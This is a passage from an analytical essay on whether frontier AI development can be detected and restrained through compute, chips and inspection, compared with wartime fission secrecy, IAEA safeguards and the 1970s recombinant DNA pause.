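Outsiders can find large concentrations of compute. Epoch AI tracks AI data centres through satellite images and building permits. It estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A rough estimate like this is enough to tell a frontier-sized site from a much smaller one.

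Suppliers can also withhold compute. Only one company can have a given chip, while a million people can use the same published method at once. Officials can count chips and work out how much training they could support, but they have no comparable way to count ideas. They also have few suppliers to watch. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

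Koonin replies that a data centre training a language model differs from one that models the weather "only in degree, not in kind". But a rule about frontier models depends mostly on degree. Koonin's own example, a model with 70 billion parameters, needs about an eightieth of Grok 4's compute if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Someone with $12 million might well be able to hide that training run in a rented cluster.

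Koonin is more convincing about what large sites are doing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier labs. Even OpenAI used only about half its compute for research in 2025, and the rest ran its products. So an inspector who counts chips from outside can tell who could train a frontier model, but not who is training one.

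The company running the chips knows what they are used for. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. An inspector with access to such records could tell training from weather forecasting. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which suggests that a limit on one project can lead researchers to use the chips for another.

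A secret frontier run as large as Grok 4's, which took 470 million chip-hours, would need about 195,000 chips to finish in 100 days. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $5 billion. They would also draw about 0.3 gigawatts if they used power at the same rate as the Anthropic and Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, where 1.1 gigawatts supports the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. A power company would certainly notice a new customer drawing that much power.

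### The falling price of a fixed capability

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute, makes that secret run smaller every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This last figure is based on the price of running models, while Epoch AI's concerns training them, so their similarity is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

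Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls threefold a year. It would cost $33 million after one year and $1.2 million after four. If nobody had revised a treaty's limit on training compute by then, the limit would permit a model far more capable than its drafters had in mind.

The true rate may be much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls several times a year, "possibly even ten times or more", but that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold. If compute fell tenfold a year, the $100 million capability would cost $10,000 after four years.

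The highest estimate here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, fits a trend at each level, and averages the trends using subjective weights. At sixtyfold a year, training the $100 million model would cost $1.7 million after one year and $7.72 after four. The four-year figure is unrealistic, because a rate measured while followers catch up with a known target can't continue until training is nearly free.

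It is more sensible to ask how long a group with $1 million would have to wait before it could train the $100 million model. The answer is log 100 ÷ log *r*, where *r* is the yearly fall in cost:

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait |
| --- | --- |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

Cheaper chips would shorten each wait. The leading models would have improved in the meantime, so the group's capability would be old, but it would still be dangerous if it could help somebody build a weapon.

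### Do the savings come from small experiments?

A small group can make these savings only if it can find or copy them at a small scale, which isn't possible for some gains. The transformer, for example, lets chips process all the words in a passage together during training, while earlier recurrent networks had to process them one after another. This advantage grows with the number of chips.

A hypothetical method saves no compute at 10^20 FLOP, but its advantage over the old method grows by 40% with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10^26 FLOP, the old method needs about 7.5 times as much compute (1.4^6). A student who tests the new method with a $190 model will see no benefit and may drop it, while a frontier company that tests it at several sizes will see the trend and save hundreds of millions of dollars.

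If much of algorithmic progress is like this, then small groups find fewer of the important improvements than the garage picture suggests, and the average rates above overstate how quickly small models get cheaper. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which fits this view, since companies would be unlikely to pay for large tests if they could learn enough from small ones.

Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would make a chokepoint harder to maintain, because a good dataset may take a large company and a lot of compute to produce but is easy to copy afterwards. Nobody has separated these sources of progress well enough to say how much of the yearly fall a small group could achieve alone. A small group can probably use a published improvement much more easily than it can discover one that only appears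 at scale.

### Many sites, smuggled chips and borrowed answers

Developers can also spread a training run over several data centres. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites periodically exchange and combine what their copies have learned. If they exchange updates rarely, ordinary network links are enough, but the copies diverge between exchanges and the same compute usually achieves less. Epoch AI mentions spreading training over more clusters as one way to keep scaling if developers can't lengthen their runs any further, so honest companies also have a reason to develop the technique.

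If the secret run described above were split across 100 sites, each site would need about 1,950 chips and 3 megawatts, making it far harder to spot by satellite. The run would still need 195,000 chips in total, or more if splitting it wastes compute. Someone has to sell or rent out those chips, so records of sales and cloud customers become more important as satellite images become less useful. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the total would fall to about 22,000 chips after two years. Splitting the run and using more efficient algorithms together are more worrying than either alone.

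Smuggling makes chip sales records less reliable. A buyer in a country that is allowed to import the chips passes them to a country that isn't, or a front company rents them to a customer whose identity it hides. Koonin notes that people have evaded export controls in other fields by routing goods through third countries. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to close gaps in the chip controls and American officials to track where the chips go after sale.

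Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few records, so the number of chips seized is only a lower bound on the number smuggled. A thousand smuggled chips are plenty for experiments or for running a downloaded model, but repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take nearly two hundred times as many, and a site with enough power to run them.

Distillation lets a developer do without many of the chips. The developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects its answers, and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The developer thus gets some of the benefit of exploration that the stronger model's owner paid for. According to Anthropic, as cited by Denain and Wu, MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from the Claude models in this way. If each exchange cost five cents (an invented price), the total would have been about $650,000, or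 roughly 0.5% of MiniMax's $141 million for research compute.

Distillation needs access to the stronger model, though, which gives the model's owner some control. Anthropic could count the exchanges because they passed through its own service. It could also limit accounts, look for suspicious patterns and refuse customers, none of which is possible once a model's weights are public. But this control is limited, because people copying the model's answers can pretend to be ordinary customers.

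### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, limits on who may train frontier models delay everybody else's access to the same capability by only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap as the time between the day a model's weights became public and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well.

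| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026.

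These averages hide differences between skills. Cyberattack skills matter more to security officials than general test scores do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

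The real gap may be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have prepared for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of four months would then be closer to eight. The post adds that some services run open models badly, which could make those models look worse on private tests than they are. Raschka points out that the lag may also understate the companies' lead, because they may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

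Even so, the timescale is months rather than decades, and large companies trained both Kimi and Ergo. A government or an agreement between companies could in principle constrain those developers before they publish the weights, but nobody can recall them afterwards.

### Few people, many agents

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays from AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents worked fewer hours than the people. At the August ratio, ten researchers would have 41 workdays of effort each day, including their own ten, if an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's.

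AI agents usually still need human supervision to do research. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge results. But agents can already do well on some research problems. The Institute for Progress describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time.

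Headcount is becoming a poor guide to what a research group can do, and the group's computing bill may be a better one. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, now uses more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth. At $7,000 a day each, ten people working 250 days a year would use $17.5 million worth, not including any computing used to train models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that agent usage at OpenAI had recently been doubling about every month.

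The agents also need resources to test their ideas. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the bottleneck shifts to the money and equipment needed to test it. The paper covers science generally, where testing may mean a clinical trial, but in AI it mostly means more compute. OpenAI likewise calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

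A thousand agents won't necessarily do a thousand times the work of one. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that standard models of growth ignore how hard it is to divide research, coordinate it and put the pieces back together, according to a summary of his report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If he is right, somebody trying to catch up with the frontier from a spare room can't make up for missing chips just by adding agents.

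Automation could still make secret research easier by reducing the number of people involved. A project that once needed fifty engineers had fifty people who might object, resign or tell a journalist. If five people can run it with agents, that weakens what seemed to be the main advantage of self-governance over inspection, which was colleagues' ability to notice violations. The project would still have to pay for compute, but a professional norm doesn't give other researchers any right to see the bill.

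### Where the small-team description fits

The description of AI research as needing few people and little equipment fits those who download a model and adapt it, and those who think of a new method and try it on a small model. It may fit them better each year as agents take over more of the programming. Chip controls barely affect either group, and a very large number of people would have to accept a norm for it to work.

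The description of AI research as a science that needs few people and little equipment doesn't fit the training of frontier models, or the large experiments companies use to choose methods for them. This work requires billions of dollars a year, as much power as a city and chips from a handful of suppliers. Companies such as MiniMax sit in between, with budgets in the hundreds of millions, and they can follow the frontier partly by learning from it. They are too big to hide from a government that wants to find them, but there are enough of them, in enough countries, that the leading companies can't set limits for the field by agreeing only among themselves.

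## Nuclear physics: secrecy among scientists, then inspection of materials

Joy, McGinnis, Scherer and Koonin all contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need large plants. But the research that led to those weapons began without them. In early 1939 a few physicists with a strong source of radioactivity could find out whether an atomic bomb was a serious possibility, and a year later the American army and navy first funded the work, with $6,000. While the research was still this cheap, physicists tried to control it by restricting what they published, and governments later controlled it through its materials.

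### Szilard's first attempt

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933. If a neutron (one of the particles in an atom's nucleus) could make a nucleus release energy and two more neutrons, those could do the same to other nuclei, starting a chain reaction. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs Szilard's response from letters and interviews. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists suspected that he was after money. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind.

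In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

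On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. Szilard said only that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the Paris group assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. In March the group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

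The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. After German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, again pressed Fermi for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the Columbia papers. Then the French result appeared, and Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep.

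Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. A chain reaction keeps going only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another fission. With two neutrons per fission, roughly the Columbia estimate, half would have to cause another fission, and a chain reaction looked barely possible. With three and a half, 29% would be enough.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that was working on the same problem. Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that secrecy was possible. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical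 Review*, knew of the plan and could tell anyone else who submitted a paper on the subject about it.

Joliot-Curie cabled back that he favoured publishing. He believed in open international science. His group also hoped to develop industrial nuclear power, and might struggle to raise the money if others published first. A bomb seemed many years away, and private copies of papers would probably reach Germany anyway. The group also did not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as it knew, only two refugees were promoting. In terms of the two-laboratory games, the French put both the danger and the probability that others would hold back too low for restraint to make sense. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

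On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Within weeks German physicists had written to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist had decided to warn his own government. Nearly everyone Szilard approached had agreed to delay publication, but the Paris group's refusal was enough to undo the agreement.

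### Editors and a committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the American government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before establishing their reputations. The committee did nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

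Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own long paper on reactors. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was in proof. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper.

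But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had carried out the first step of Turner's process. They hadn't seen any connection between their work and fission. A norm against publishing dangerous results couldn't have restrained them, because they didn't know their result was dangerous.

Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and by then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up a system that didn't rely on authors to spot the danger. Breit worked through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who circulated it to a subcommittee of physicists and reported their verdict. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers for publication, and a limited number of researchers could read the rest. Breit told the editors that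 he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, replied that he would have opposed the system six months earlier, but physicists were now "essentially on a war basis".

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, calls the arrangement "a purely voluntary one" and very successful. According to the report, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, also sat on Breit's subcommittee, so Weart isn't quite right to say that the government took no part.

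Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was falling to the German army as the letters went out. Breit also needed fewer people to agree, since the Europeans had already stopped publishing and only American editors and authors remained. Nobody had to watch the authors, because anyone who wanted to publish in a journal had to show the paper to an editor first. The only penalty was losing the publication.

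Physicists also gave up little under this system, since they could continue their experiments and receive credit later. Szilard was meanwhile trying to speed up the research, and had worked with Albert Einstein to get government support for it. He wanted to keep results from Germany, so his campaign is a poor precedent for people who want researchers to stop or slow their own work.

### The graphite measurement

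The campaign's best-known success concerns a single number. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen. Graphite was much easier to obtain.

A nucleus's absorption cross section is an area, given here in millibarns (mb), that measures how readily it absorbs neutrons. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's at 3.0 mb, low enough to be promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked him to keep the figure secret, and he did.

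In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German industrial graphite in Heidelberg and measured its neutron absorption at 9.2 millibarns (mb). After subtracting their estimate of what the impurities absorbed, they arrived at 7.5 mb for pure carbon, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a carbon reactor could not work above 7.8 mb, so Bothe advised against carbon. The Germans relied on heavy water from Norway instead. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, notes that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply. Weart suggests that Fermi's figure, had he published it, might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

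Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed the measurements and disagree. Both sides worked out absorption from *L*, which measures how far neutrons diffuse through the graphite:

σ_absorption = 1 ÷ (3 × *N*² × σ_scattering × *L*²)

Here *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume, and σ_scattering measures how readily neutrons bounce off them. Both sides took σ_scattering to be about 4 barns (a barn is 1,000 mb). The correct value is 4.9 barns, so their absorption figures were roughly a fifth too high. With the modern value, Bothe's graphite has an absorption cross-section of 7.7 mb, compared with about 3.15 mb for pure carbon.

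Most of the difference comes from boron, whose absorption Bothe had attributed to the carbon. The German graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million, each with an absorption cross-section of about 619 barns under these conditions. The boron therefore added 7 × 10⁻⁶ × 619 barns, or 4.3 mb, which is more than the carbon itself contributed.

A published figure of 3.0 mb might have made Bothe suspect the graphite sample. But Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3 mb from theory in 1939, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany was also desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because steelmakers needed it.

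American graphite was marginal too. Park and colleagues think Fermi got his low figure through experimental error, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 mb. The Americans succeeded with graphite after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. If this account is right, publication in 1940 might have led the Germans to look for purer graphite some months earlier, but they would still have had trouble making it.

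### Spies, parallel work and a gap in the journals

There are other reasons to doubt that secrecy made much difference. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) write in *Nuclear Fission* that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer, although nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build it. Weart lists American, French, German and Soviet researchers whose unpublished work between June 1939 and February 1940 led them to conclude that a reactor would work if they could find a suitable moderator.

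Physicists also published some useful papers despite the efforts at secrecy. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a paper that Rudolf Peierls published in Britain in 1940 after wondering whether he should. It was about critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Two Soviet physicists used the paper to calculate a critical mass of 10 kilograms for a bomb. The German invasion stopped their work in June 1941.

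Editors could not stop spies. A secret British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviets copied that design for their first test in 1949.

The halt in publication was itself a clue to the secret work. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov went through the journals to catch up on fission. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. Flerov concluded that these countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. TIME magazine had also reported the censorship, adding that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because so little new research was not secret.

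Flerov's letter may not have changed anything. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw it. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, but Holloway connects that order with intelligence about German work. Still, Flerov's inference was sound, and such inferences are hard to prevent. Breit's committee could have hidden the gap in publications only with a steady supply of harmless fission papers, and most of the physicists who might have written them had gone into war work.

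*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts as a possible precedent for AI and found at best limited or ambiguous success. That assessment seems fair, since the physicists voluntarily kept a secret for several years but there is little evidence that this changed who got the bomb.

### From papers to materials

In the spring of 1946 the physicist Richard Tolman sent Tate a statement that the army wanted to relax wartime secrecy and release useful scientific information (APS News, 2024). But that August the Atomic Energy Act made secrecy a permanent part of American law. It defined all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power as "restricted data", which stayed secret unless a new Atomic Energy Commission released it.

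Restricted data was secret even if no official had stamped it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have created a secret, which is why people call such information "born secret". Loke gives this as an example of a government formalising what scientists had begun. Scientists who ignored Breit had faced only their colleagues' disapproval, but under the law anyone who disclosed restricted data could go to prison.

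The Act also made the government the owner of fissionable material in the United States. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, also hoped to control the raw material abroad. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But the Soviet Union found large deposits in eastern Germany the next year, and prospectors later found uranium in many kinds of rock. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium.

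Uranium ore therefore made a poor chokepoint. Bomb-ready material makes a much better one, because a country needs large plants to enrich uranium (raise its share of the rare form, uranium-235) or to make plutonium in a reactor and separate it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them.

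Its inspectors do much of this by bookkeeping. For each plant and period they work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors judge the result against a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At a large plant, measurement errors alone can exceed this amount. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. So they also seal containers, install cameras and take samples from surfaces.

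Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the agency's record extraordinarily successful except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and add that it could not reverse North Korea's programme. Iraq enriched uranium at sites it hadn't declared, so the records at the sites inspectors visited could still match the material there. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and the agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work.

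In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found from samples that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It later expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons) and tested a bomb in 2006. The penalty for cheating was too low to deter North Korea, whereas the problem in Iraq was the low chance of detection.

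### How far AI resembles fission

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, favour controlling chips but point out two weaknesses in the comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and countries can download open-weight models, unlike plutonium.

Frontier AI also needs large, visible facilities, but inspectors couldn't monitor it by counting chips the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Plutonium removed from a plant leaves a shortfall in the stock, whereas a company that uses its chips for a forbidden training run still has all of them afterward. An inspector would therefore have to count chip-hours and check what they were used for.

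As Koonin argues, AI's civilian uses mean that restraint requires giving up more than it did with nuclear weapons. In 1939 the mere prospect of industrial power helped dissuade French physicists from secrecy, and AI companies already earn revenue from civilian uses.

Nuclear physics in 1939 was also a very small field. Weart says only two groups, in Paris and New York, were doing the crucial neutron experiments, and their members knew each other or had friends in common. The two groups still failed to agree. The leading AI companies are few enough to talk to each other, but companies and researchers outside that circle can post a paper or a model online without going through an editor like Tate.

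The physicists' greatest advantage was a shared enemy. Those in New York, Paris and London all feared Hitler, so each could see why the others would keep quiet. American and Chinese AI researchers have no such common enemy. A company that hides its methods from a foreign rival is following Szilard's example, but it may be doing so to race faster. If the technology is dangerous whoever builds it, the rivals have to reach an agreement with each other, which Szilard never tried to do with the Germans.

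### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have both proposed an international agency for AI like the IAEA. Supporters want it to set safety standards, do technical research, carry out inspections, and help countries share the benefits of AI. Mauricio Baker, who studied how states verify nuclear arms control, argues that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

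Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model. They argue that nuclear weapons need special materials with measurable signatures, whereas AI is general-purpose software that nobody can contain, especially once developers publish it. They would prefer staged approval of AI products, like the US Food and Drug Administration's process for medicines, and an international body that gathers evidence, like the UN's climate panel. Their argument is strong for models that anyone can download but weaker for frontier training, which they concede can require heavy investment and supercomputers. Approval at the point of sale would also miss models that a company uses only in-house.

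They also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Their point about consensus still matters, because after Hiroshima nobody had to debate whether an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. They cite the difficulty of monitoring software, the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. Many propose combining functions from several institutions rather than copying one.

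But Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers terms for discussing deterrence and arms races, provides examples of policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This finding is persuasive but limited, because Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and people who find the comparison useless are less likely to write such works.

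One warning concerns the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained by keeping the bomb from everyone else. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

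## The pause on recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

The physicists of 1940 continued their experiments but stopped publishing them. In 1974 a group of American biologists went further and asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous they were.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. If they attach the result to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, the bacteria will copy the added DNA too and may make the proteins it encodes.

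In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA that could multiply in *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, the fear was that bacteria carrying cancer genes or antibiotic resistance would infect laboratory workers and spread from them to everyone else.

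Recombinant DNA research also needed few people and little equipment. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) worked out a practical method for cloning DNA in early 1973. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, recalls that virtually any laboratory with modest skills in genetics and biochemistry could use it. The case is therefore a fair test of whether researchers can restrain work that is cheap and spread across many laboratories.

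### Two letters

Boyer described the results in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. A listener said, "now we can put together any DNAs we want to", and the next morning most of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote to the Academy that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem, and *Science* published their letter. The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee.

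In July 1974 the committee published its answer, usually called the Berg letter. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have;
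- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biological research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

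A biologist could read this list and know whether a planned experiment was on it, so McGinnis's objection to an oath for AI researchers, that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries matter, did not apply. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, notes that the committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. Scientists could still do plenty of exciting work. For example, David Hogness, who had signed the letter, reported late in 1974 that his group had cloned fruit-fly DNA in bacteria.

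According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the pause, although many protested. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a federal bioethics commission in 1997, says only that no violations are known. This more careful claim is the better one, because nobody was inspecting laboratories. Still, a biologist who broke the pause would have gained little without publishing the result, and publishing it would have revealed the violation.

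The pause also lasted only seven months, and everyone knew a meeting was coming to reconsider it. Cook-Deegan adds that researchers held back at first because they were worried about the hazard, but soon saw that a breach could make the public lose trust in the whole field. In the two-laboratory games, that loss of trust lowers the payoff for racing alone, because the racer would also have to obey whatever law Congress passed in response.

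### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but 16 reporters and a few lawyers also came. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA hurt somebody. By Grace's account, this frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The organisers hadn't planned a vote, but the participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly supported the organisers' document.

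In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principle that the more dangerous an experiment might be, the better its containment should be. They described four levels of containment.

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
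| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a mist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could make an organism severely harmful | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

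The Asilomar participants thought researchers should not yet do some experiments at any level of containment. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make a harmful product.

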